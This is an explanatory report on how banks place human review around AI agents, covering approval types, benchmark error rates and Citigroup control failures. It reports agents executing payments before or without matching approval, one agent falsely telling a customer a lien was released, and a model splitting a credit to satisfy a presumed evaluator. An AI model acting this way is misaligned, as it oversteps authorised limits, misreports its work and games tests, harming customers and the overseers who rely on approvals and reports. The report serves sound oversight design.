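# Human Review of AI Agents in Banks: Approval Before Execution and Sampling Afterwards

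## Where can a person check an AI agent's work in a bank?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the software behind chatbots, to plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software. An agent with access to a bank's systems can look up a charge, decide that the bank owes the customer a refund, and post it, whereas a chatbot can tell the customer how to ask for one. Banks have begun to use agents for this sort of work in customer service, payments and compliance, and each must decide when an employee checks what the agent has done or is about to do.

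Banks used such checks long before AI. Under a rule called maker-checker, the person who prepares a transaction may not also approve it. For example, one clerk enters a payment and a second clerk releases it. When an AI agent prepares the payment, it takes the maker's place. The bank must then decide how much of the checking a person still does, and when.

The agents discussed here belong to the bank. Customers' own agents are the subject of a separate dispute. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms so that customers who use such agents bear the risk, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

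### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a hotel charged her card $200 twice. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*), and analysts at the research firm IDC describe the work as labor-intensive, with a good deal of manual review. An agent could take her case through six stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | A mistake that could enter here | Where a person can step in |
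|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | Turns the message into a merchant, a date, an amount and a complaint | Treats a double charge as an unrecognised one | Escalation, if the message is unclear |
| Gather records | Searches card transactions, earlier claims and account notes | Misses a refund the hotel has already paid | Escalation, if records conflict or are missing |
| Decide | Applies the refund policy and proposes a credit or a refusal | Uses the wrong time limit | Blocking approval, escalation or batch sign-off, before anything takes effect |
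| Post the credit | Enters $200 on the account | Credits the wrong account, or posts twice | Sampling, once the credit has taken effect |
| Write to the customer | Drafts and sends the reply | Promises a date the bank cannot meet | Blocking approval, escalation or batch sign-off of the draft |
| Update the file | Records the evidence and the reason, then closes the case | Gives a reason that the evidence does not support | Sampling of the closed case |

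During the first three stages the agent mostly reads and reasons. Posting the credit is the first step that moves money, so a checkpoint belongs just before it. A bank that checks only credits will miss every wrongful refusal, because the agent posts no credit when it refuses a refund. A refusal takes effect through the letter, so refusals need a checkpoint before the letter is sent.

*Agentic AI and Banks*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, describes an agent that could collect the missing documents in a loan file, look for inconsistencies and prepare the file for final review. In a fraud case, it could assemble account histories and recommend next steps before a person gets involved, so that person would see evidence the agent had already chosen.

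### Four kinds of review

Under blocking approval, the workflow stops until a person approves or rejects a specific proposed action. The agent has already filled in the account, the amount and the reason, but the bank holds the $200 and the customer waits until a reviewer gets to the request.

Under exception-only escalation, an AI agent's actions run without review unless a rule or score sends them to a person first. Payments executives interviewed for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* said, roughly, that people set the limits, software acts within them, and transactions outside them go back to employees. Payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine which transactions go back. Most customers don't have to wait for a review, but a wrong refund with no unusual features never reaches a reviewer.

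In batch sign-off, one person releases many prepared actions with a single decision. For example, the agent might process a morning's claims and prepare several hundred credits, which a supervisor then releases from a list. The decision comes before the money moves, as with blocking approval, but the supervisor may have opened only a few of the files.

With post-execution sampling, people review a selected share of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. For example, a reviewer checks the evidence in a closed case to decide whether a refund was right. Sampling does not delay the customer, but it cannot stop a mistake before it takes effect, and nobody reviews the cases outside the sample.

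A bank can combine these arrangements, such as by holding large refunds for approval and sampling the small ones. It can also build the routing into software between the agent and the bank's systems. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, unveiled an industry white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'*, the paper's checkpoints verify and record a proposed action before the agent executes it. They determine whether the bank has registered the agent, which controls apply to the action, and how to handle it. An audit log keeps the record and the basis for the decision. A rule that sends certain refunds to a person would fit in the step that determines how to handle the action.

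Regulators use different terms, which don't map exactly onto the four kinds. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, uses three of them in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. "Human-in-the-loop" means that people approve all the AI's decisions, which is blocking approval applied to everything. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people intervene periodically or only where necessary. This can cover both escalation, where a person sees a doubtful refund before it goes out, and periodic checking, where a person sees it perhaps weeks later, or never. "Human-in-command" means that people decide how much autonomy the agent has and what limits it works under. The draft also lists "contestability", the customer's route to appeal against an outcome. An outsider therefore learns little from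 a bank's report of a "human in the loop" unless the bank also says which actions wait for approval and who gives it.

### Before or after, and whether the bank can undo it

Auditors call a control preventive if it stops an error before it takes effect and detective if it finds the error afterwards. Blocking approval and batch sign-off are preventive, while sampling is detective. Exception-only escalation is preventive for the cases it sends to a person and provides no human control over the rest.

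A single review can prevent some errors and only detect others. If the bank lets the agent post a credit but holds the letter for approval, the reviewer can stop a bad letter before it is sent. If she finds that the credit was also wrong, somebody has to recover the money because it has already been posted.

How much that matters depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and cheaply the bank can undo an action. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. He was talking about agents that act for customers, but the same is true no matter who runs the agent. A mistaken credit to the bank's own customer is easier to correct because the bank keeps the ledger, though the customer may have spent the money by the time anyone notices. If the bank wrongly refuses a customer $200,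 it can pay later, but that doesn't undo the weeks the customer spent without the money, and some customers will not ask a second time.

The Financial Stability Board's draft applies this logic to payments. The controls it describes include human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and a ban on agents accessing payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the payment. Under the ban, the agent could still do every stage of the refund except the posting.

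### Approving a plan, an action or a result

"A person approved it" can mean that someone approved the agent's plan before it acted, the actions themselves, or the result after it finished.

In the hotel case, the agent's plan might be to find both charges, check that both have settled, credit one of them, and write to the customer. A reviewer who approves this plan has checked the method. She can notice if the agent proposes to skip a required step or open records it doesn't need, but she can't notice a wrong amount because the agent hasn't looked anything up yet. Her approval also doesn't limit what the agent does next unless software enforces the plan's limits. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways" (quoted in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic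 AI*). PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a related passage about highly autonomous systems that act outside intended boundaries and take unauthorized or erroneous actions.

Approving a single action covers less, but it gives the reviewer an exact instruction, such as a $200 credit to a named account, that she can compare with the claim. If the screen shows only the instruction, though, she can't tell that the hotel already refunded the charge and the agent missed the entry. Two credits for the same charge can also each look correct if they go to different reviewers.

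A reviewer of the finished case can check whether the claim, evidence, decision, credit, letter and file note agree with one another. This is the fullest check, but usually also the latest. It can still prevent errors if the agent prepares the whole case and executes none of it until a person signs. Otherwise it is a detective control, which finds errors only after the agent has acted, even if the bank calls it approval.

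### What banks let agents do in 2026

At BNY, a large US bank, a person checks the agent's replies before they are sent. When a fund manager emails about a transfer that has not settled, the agent reads the message, pulls the records and drafts a reply, which a human manager must review and approve before it goes out. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) takes this account from a case study that Microsoft published in May. PYMNTS also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. That is a large drop in backlog, but it doesn't show how many replies were right or how often managers changed a draft.

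The closest match to the refund example is AI Agent Assist, which the Canadian bank BMO announced on 6 November 2026 to help resolve clients' credit card transaction issues. According to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026), BMO intends the tool for use by its employees, so a member of staff stays between the agent and the client. That check is stronger if the employee examines the evidence than if they only pass on the answer.

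At a European digital bank with around 10 million users, an AI agent answers customers directly. Software screens every conversation before and after the agent responds, including for financial advice the agent should not give and complaints that need flagging. This automated screening is a preventive control but not human review. Both this account and the accompanying 98% quality assurance score come from the vendor, Gradient Labs, in *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026).

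These prominent cases probably make the industry look further along than it is. In November 2025, a Capgemini executive estimated in American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI* that "less than 10% or so" of banks had critical AI workloads in production. By July 2026, the Singapore banks DBS, OCBC and UOB were redesigning client onboarding, compliance and advisory work around agents, but a compliance software executive told The Business Times that many banks were still running pilots in controlled environments.

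Official advice has moved towards closer supervision. By late 2025, BNY had deployed 100 "digital employees" with their own logins and a human manager to report to, American Banker noted, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggested in its June draft that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped the suggestion from the final version. The board now asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports. The guidance is not binding, and each bank chooses its own triggers.

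### An invented refund operation

The four kinds of review are easier to compare with numbers if we separate the errors a reviewer could find from those she does find. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions shown to a reviewer that she recognises as wrong. It excludes wrong actions that nobody shows her. A reviewer who sees half of the wrong refunds and recognises nine in ten of those has a catch rate of 90%, but she catches only 45% of all wrong refunds.

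Errors can also be isolated or systematic. An isolated error occurs in one case and has no cause shared with other cases, such as a misread date on one blurred receipt. A systematic error is the same mistake repeated in every case that meets some condition. If the agent reads the day as the month on every claim from overseas merchants, it may reject many valid claims as too late, even though each file looks in order.

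The following bank is invented, as are its error rate and the cost of a review. Its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

- The agent handles 10,000 refund cases a day.
- Isolated errors occur in 1% of cases and cost $200 each.
- One review takes 5 minutes and costs $4.
- The reviewer's catch rate is 80%.
- A separate fault may begin, on a day nobody knows in advance, to corrupt 50 further cases a day.

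## What goes wrong when AI agents do banking work?

The invented bank's 1% error rate was chosen for convenience. The best public evidence on what agents get wrong comes from simulated banks, where a researcher can record every transaction and compare it with the right answer. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 banking tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. No model fully completed more than 55% of its attempts.

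### Fifty tasks in two simulated banks

In 25 of the tasks, the agent received a single assignment and worked alone. It could search customer records, loan agreements, bank policies and emails, and post transactions. In the other 25, it worked for a simulated relationship manager, whose replies came from another language model. The manager supplied facts when asked, changed instructions partway through, and approved or refused requests through a queue.

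The work included loan payoffs, supplier payments, collateral releases and the division of trust assets. These jobs are longer than resolving a duplicate hotel charge. The reference solution to a typical single assignment opened 15 documents and made 33 tool calls, each a request to other software, such as looking up a balance or posting a credit.

Code compared the recorded transactions and approvals with what each task required. A language model judged what code could not check, such as whether a letter described the state of a loan truthfully. An attempt earned a full pass only if it met every requirement, and failing a mandatory one reduced its score to zero. When a second model regraded the attempts, the two models agreed about 98% of the time on whether an attempt had fully passed.

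The full-pass rates ran from 34% to 55%. Far fewer tasks went right all eight times.

| Model | Single assignments: full passes | Single assignments: tasks passed all eight times | With a manager: full passes | With a manager: tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |
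| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |

Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks with a manager at least once, but it passed none of them every time. A bank that tried each task once before launch could easily have approved Grok for work that it would often get wrong. The ranking of the models deserves less attention, because scores based on 25 tasks are imprecise. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55%, with a 95% interval of 39.5% to 70%.

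A bank's own agent could get a smaller or larger share of payments wrong than these figures suggest. An attempt could fail without misdirecting any money. In an equipment-financing task, 31 of 32 attempts failed at least partly because the agent rewrote a review note and dropped the statement that the supporting papers were already attached. The tasks also don't represent a bank's daily work, in which simple refunds would far outnumber partner distributions. The simulated banks' software executed payments that had no approval, which a real payment system could refuse to do. But real records are messier and far more numerous, which could make errors more common.

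The study has other weaknesses. Rupawalla is its only author, and he keeps the task environments private, so outsiders can't rerun them without his help. He built the tasks with help from language models, including some that he tested. Grok, which wrote the manager's replies, and both grading models were also among the models tested. During development, some agents identified the task as a possible test. In one run, Gemini split a $204 credit into two deposits because it reasoned that the evaluator needed to see two. The individual cases are firmer evidence than the averages because they rest on recorded amounts that readers can add up.

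### Double fees, wrong shares and unfinished work

One task was to credit a customer for two merchant returns, less processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. The agent could either credit the net amounts or credit the full amounts and then charge the fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. All four models made this mistake. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up with $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09, a shortfall of $344.20.

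A reviewer who sees one posting at a time would probably find nothing wrong, since each credit is a correct net amount and each fee is a real fee. The error appears only when someone adds up all four postings. A bank with many such returns would repeat the same error in each one, leaving hundreds of customers short by exactly their fees.

Models from different companies can make the same mistake. In a supplier-payment task, the agent had to work out how much of a $40,000 credit line was still available. The correct answer was $7,686.22, but in 31 of 32 attempts the agent instructed payments of $19,000, the figure it would get by not subtracting the $11,313.78 the borrower had already drawn. In the remaining attempt it instructed $24,200. In an attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent had looked up the drawn amount but left it out of the calculation. A bank that uses one model to check another's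 work shouldn't assume that the check will catch such errors.

In another task, three business partners had to share $40,000 in cash according to agreed percentages, after allowing for assets each had already received. One partner's assets included an unpaid claim of $275. Gemini left the claim out of the calculation in all eight attempts and Grok in seven. The payouts still added up to $40,000, but one partner got $165 too much and the other two got $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

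Agents also failed to carry out correct decisions. In the single assignments, the graders accepted the agent's main decision in 574 of 800 attempts. In 173 of those, or 30%, the agent left required actions undone. One task was to trace the source of a customer's funds. The agent assessed the receipts correctly in 30 of 32 attempts, but it also updated the draft and opened follow-up requests linked to the right customer workflow in only one. In the hotel case, an agent could correctly decide to refund the $200 but never post the refund, and a reviewer who had approved the decision would have no reason to look again.

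In a pilot of 16 runs, Rupawalla tested a simple remedy, adding a list of required outcomes to the instructions. Agents finished one task in all four runs with the list and in none of the four without it. They mostly finished a second task with or without the list. Sixteen runs are too few to establish whether the list helps.

An agent can also report unfinished work as done. After a truck sale, one agent told the customer in a letter that the bank had released its lien on the title, but another department had not yet processed the agent's request for the release. The customer might act on the letter.

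### Missed disclosures and unverified claims

Most of the errors so far leave a wrong balance or a missing entry, but some leave the account looking correct. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank that wants a customer to confirm an oral error report in writing must say so when the customer makes the report and give an address. If an agent files the dispute but doesn't give this notice, the dispute record looks the same as if it had.

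*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, several of them small or old, with simulated customers and scored the result and the process separately. Across 20 banking tasks, 94.29% of runs (132 of 140) reached the right result, but only 5.71% (8 runs) also followed the required process. The second figure is harsh, because a single failed item failed the whole run and a language model judged many of the items. On 120 transcripts that a human expert also reviewed, the language model's verdicts matched the expert's 88% of the time. Yu and colleagues do not treat a failed run as proof of a legal breach. Still, the gap is so wide that a bank that checks only whether the dispute exists will learn very little about whether its agent gives the notices.

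In an older test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), models attempted 97 customer-service tasks for an imaginary financial firm with about 700 policy and product documents. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try, and no model completed more than 13.4% on all four tries. The top score has since risen to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which calls the test τ³-Banking.

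Shi and colleagues describe mistakes that new employees also tend to make. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit. The firm automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them. In another task, the agent files a dispute and the system shows it as under review. The customer then claims that all her disputes have been approved and asks for the credits. Many agents went ahead without checking the claim, even though a refund agent will hear such claims constantly.

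There is less evidence from live banks, and public descriptions of the agents at BNY and at Gradient Labs' client don't include a count of wrong actions. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, news agencies reported in October 2026 that some agents inside US customers' accounts had attempted more than their users asked, although no losses were confirmed. Those agents belonged to the customers, not the banks.

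### How small error rates accumulate

A low error rate at each step can still produce a high error rate for the whole case. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability *p*, and the workflow has *n* steps, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The hotel refund has six stages. With a 1% error rate at each stage, the agent gets all six right in 94.1% of cases (0.99<sup>6</sup>), and the other 5.9% contain an error. For the invented bank, that would mean about 585 faulty cases a day instead of 100. To keep the error rate for the whole case at 1%, the agent could make a mistake at each stage only about once in 600 times.

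Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error. Rupawalla's typical reference solution has 33 steps, and with a 1% error rate per step, 28% of runs that long would contain at least one error. The agents in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking assignments, made up to 539 calls to a language model for one task. With a 1% error rate per call, fewer than one in 200 runs of that length would be free of errors.

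The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. This is often false. For example, a blurred receipt can cause errors in the reading, the decision and the letter in the same case. The share of refunds containing an error could range from 1%, if the six stages always failed together, to 6%, if no two ever failed in the same case. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range. The formula also counts mistakes that the agent notices and corrects before they do harm.

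Bank-World's repeated attempts show that a similar assumption, that each attempt at a task succeeds or fails independently, can be badly wrong. A model with an independent 55% chance of passing each attempt would pass all eight attempts at a task less than 1% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all eight on 32% of the single assignments (eight tasks) and failed all eight on five others, so its failures depended heavily on the task. A list of the kinds of case its agent gets wrong would therefore be more useful to a bank than a single average rate.

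### Payments without a matching approval

Blocking approval is supposed to stop these errors before they reach an account, but it works only if the agent waits for the approval. Rupawalla checked whether agents did so in nine tasks that required the manager's approval for a specific action and amount. Agents carried out such actions in 255 attempts, and in 41 of them (16%) they had no matching prior approval. In 31 of the 41, the action had not been approved at all. In the other ten, the amount differed from the approved one, and was higher in five and lower in five.

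In the clearest case, which involved a reserve account, the manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence for a larger sum and asked for approval of $51,800. It read the new request, which was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway, about a minute and a half later. The manager approved the request three minutes after that. Anyone who opened the file the next day would find a transfer and an approval for the same amount, and would have to compare the times to see that the approval came second.

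The five payments below the approved amount are still a risk, even though they look harmless. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, paid off a truck loan with the correct sum, $33,953.34, when the approval was for $33,973.81. The customer lost nothing, but the agent used an approval for one exact amount to pay another, and the next difference might be larger or exceed the approved amount. Grok had no mismatches in 67 attempts, while Gemini had 17 in 64. Because models vary this much, a bank would be unwise to rely on the model to match the approved amount when the bank's software could refuse any payment that doesn't.

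### Approvals that the software fails to carry out

The software around the model can also lose the reviewer's decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models and agent toolkits to see whether rejected actions stay undone and whether approved actions are carried out if their conditions still hold. Most discussion of approval is about stopping rejected actions, but in these tests the more common failure was that approved actions weren't carried out.

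The first test used three models and 100 cases from a simulated retailer's service desk. Each model ran each case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took effect. After seven of the 300 approvals, the agent left work unfinished. In one case, it cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. At least one of the seven was justified, because the agent found a price difference on an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it.

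Larger losses came from the toolkits that developers use to pause an agent for approval and restart it afterwards. In a toolkit called CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after the pause. The software had saved the approval, but its scheduler no longer listed the action as waiting. When the researchers fixed this, all 672 ran. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two parallel actions in one reply, only one ran. This happened in all three tasks the researchers tried, and sending the replies separately avoided it. In a bank, a reviewer's screen could show a refund as approved while the customer waits for money that the software will never send.

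A third toolkit, Agno, had the opposite problem in simulated banking. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment settled, so the transfer would now breach the reserve. The transfer ran anyway in all four such cases with each of the three models. In a related test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another in a new message, but the software executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. Both failures need a gap between approval and execution, and a longer wait in a queue or a paused workflow gives the account more time to change.

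Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services. They started with 100 and were able to compare Approve and Reject fairly in 59. Four of those went ahead after a rejection. Three never checked which button the person had pressed, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video or publish a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four diagrams included an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them.

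These rates don't show how often deployed systems fail, because the researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble and repeated many of them. The 672 CrewAI approvals, for example, came from only 42 proposed actions. But a bank can run the same test on its own system at little cost by approving and rejecting identical cases in a test environment and then checking the accounts.

### Tying the approval to the action

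The first fix is to tie each approval to an exact action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small separate program holds the password or key that releases the action, and the agent never holds it. In the hotel refund example, when the reviewer approves the $200 credit, the system would record the evidence she saw, her identity, the version of the bank's policy, and a digital fingerprint of the exact instruction.

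Before it posts the credit, the program computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the original. If the agent has changed $200 to $2,000, the fingerprints differ, and the program blocks the payment and sends it back for review. The program also confirms that the workflow passed through the required approval step. If the payment system doesn't respond, the program tries again with the same reference number, so a payment system that detects the repeated number won't post the credit twice. A rule this strict would have stopped each of the 41 mismatched actions in Bank-World from going through when it did.

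Checking the fingerprint would not have stopped the transfer that breached the reserve, because neither the amount nor the account had changed. To stop such a transfer, the program has to recheck the conditions of the approval against the account's current state just before it pays. The bank must first write those conditions in a form that software can test, such as "the balance stays above $5,000" or "no refund has posted for this charge". Even then, another payment could go through between the check and the posting unless the bank's ledger does both in one operation. The design in *Guarded Commits* does not lock the account.

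Finally, the bank has to check the resulting record rather than rely on the agent's report. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved work and removing an item only when the account shows that the action took effect. This list would expose the approved refund that never ran. It would also expose some of the unfinished work in Bank-World, if somebody had listed the follow-up requests and file updates as well as the payments.

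The evidence for the full design is still weak. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it by replaying 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance, none of them from a bank, and did not compare it with a working approval system. They also assume that the program holding the key and the store of approvals are sound. Binding protects the reviewer's decision even when it is wrong. If she approves the two credits and two fees in the merchant-return task one by one, the customer is still $344.20 short, even though every fingerprint matches and every posting reaches the ledger.

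## How many errors does an approver catch?

Blocking approval is a filter: it removes the errors that the reviewer recognises and lets the rest through. If a share *e* of the agent's actions are wrong and the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, then

share of actions still wrong after review = *e* × (1 − *c*)

At the invented bank, the agent gets 100 of its 10,000 daily cases wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors let 20 through. If they caught only 50%, they would let 50 through, and the bank would still pay for more than 800 hours of reading a day.

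The formula leaves out correct refunds that reviewers reject by mistake. If reviewers reject 1% of the 9,900 correct refunds, 99 customers a day wait longer for money the bank owes them or never receive it. These mistaken rejections outnumber the 80 errors the reviewers stop.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose 15 of the 100 wrong cases look fine on the reviewer's screen because the agent never pulled the record that would expose them. A reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 has caught 80 of the 85 she could have, or 94%. Reading more carefully would catch at most five more. To catch the other 15, she would need the records the agent didn't pull.

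### Adding a second approver

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss 20% of that 20%, or four of the 100 errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives a similar example, in which one inspector catches 70% of faults, two would catch 91% and three 97.3%. But Cymek warns that people who check the same work can rarely be considered independent.

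One reason is that the reviewers look at the same information. In the example above, the first reviewer leaves five errors that are visible on the screen and 15 that are not. A second reviewer with the same screen will catch nearly all of the five and none of the 15. About 15 errors therefore get through instead of four, and a third reviewer would make almost no difference.

The other reason is that reviewers rely on each other. Each may read less carefully because a colleague checks the same work. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked an automated system less when they worked in pairs. In one study, the two together checked it about as much as one person alone.

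### Three errors at Citigroup

In August 2020, Citigroup was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent about $894 million of its own money, repaying a loan that was not due until 2023. One person had entered the payment, a second had checked it, and a senior manager had approved it. The trial judge found in 2021 that all three believed changing one field in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank. Under the bank's manual, they needed to change three fields. Because they all had the same wrong belief, the second and third reviews added very little.

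Citigroup noticed the error the next day and sent recall notices, which brought back about $385 million, according to the legal research service Midpage (2022). Ten asset managers kept roughly $500 million. The trial judge let them keep it, but an appeals court ruled for the bank in September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022), more than two years after the error.

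The second error involved warnings rather than a second approver. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order minute by minute. The trader checked the total in only one field. Because a data feed was down, the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

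A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England notes that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others with one click. A final confirmation box showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic limits contained most of the error. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion before the orders left the trader's system, and the trading system rejected or suspended a further $170 billion. At 09:07, eleven minutes after the first pop-up, the trader opened a separate risk screen, which showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the orders, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* puts the fines from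 two regulators at £61.6 million, part of which was for earlier failings.

People monitoring the trades did worse than the software. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

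The third case had a preparer and a checker, as maker-checker requires. In March 2024, a sanctions filter blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. Technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros and a second official assigned to check the transaction missed them, so in April the bank credited the account with $81 trillion.

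A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the payment 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. These details come from a Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times republished as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

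In both later cases, somebody found the error by looking at a different number, the trader's total exposure in one and the bank's balances in the other. Someone approving refunds could get similar help from a screen that shows the proposed instruction along with the customer's balance and every other credit for the same charge.

The three cases show that a checker can miss even an absurdly large amount, but not how often checkers fail, because nobody has published the number of mistakes that Citigroup's checkers stopped. Fortune (2025) cites experts who call errors on the scale of $81 trillion extremely rare. According to the Financial Times report, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for the industry.

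### Rare errors

Experiments can measure catch rates because the researcher knows where every error is. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

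The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In eye-tracking studies of radiologists, more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist had not looked at closely, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

The invented bank's agent also gets 1% of its cases wrong. If its reviewers behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment, they would let 30 of the 100 errors through instead of seven. Reviewers would therefore miss a larger share of a better agent's errors, though fewer errors would reach customers overall. If half of all actions are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of those, 3.5% of actions are still wrong after review. If 1% are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those, the figure is 0.3%. The better agent makes one-fiftieth as many errors, but about one-twelfth as many get through review, so the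 improvement is smaller than the agent's error rate alone suggests.

Unlike someone searching an image, a reviewer reading a refund file can follow a checklist and knows which fields to compare. The checklist should reduce errors from stopping early, but it won't help when she looks at an entry and doesn't take it in.

### Checking work that a machine has already checked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without properly weighing the evidence against it, and it can affect people who appear to be working hard. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in images of circuit boards. A control group worked alone, while the other group received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter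 the robot missed five defects.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five (about 85%), and people working after the robot found 3.3 (about 66%), so the second group missed more than twice as many. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area, and rated their effort similarly. A bank would not detect a difference like this by monitoring how long its reviewers keep each file open.

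Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. They point to an earlier experiment in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that revealed an error, but missed the error and could not recall the information afterwards. In another study, most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not realise that the mode was wrong for the situation.

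The circuit-board study is small, and five missed defects per person are too few for an exact percentage. Cymek's later experiments give a more encouraging result. In a task made to resemble mammography work, participants searched noisy images for a letter E. In the first experiment, neither member of a pair saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% that two independent inspectors of the same skill would find.

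In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks disappeared for the final block of images, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but they did not find significantly fewer targets in the final block than people working alone. Pairs found an average of 6.1 of the nine targets, and individuals found 3.2.

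Those targets were hard to see, and different people missed different ones, which is when a second look helps most. The Revlon approvers all missed the same thing for the same reason. A bank could make its second check less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes by hiding the earlier decision. In the hotel case, the reviewer would see the claim and the card transactions, decide what refund was due, and only then see the agent's proposal. This takes longer than reading a proposal and approving it, so it probably makes sense only for large or irreversible actions.

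### People overseeing AI agents

The nearest thing to a large count of approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

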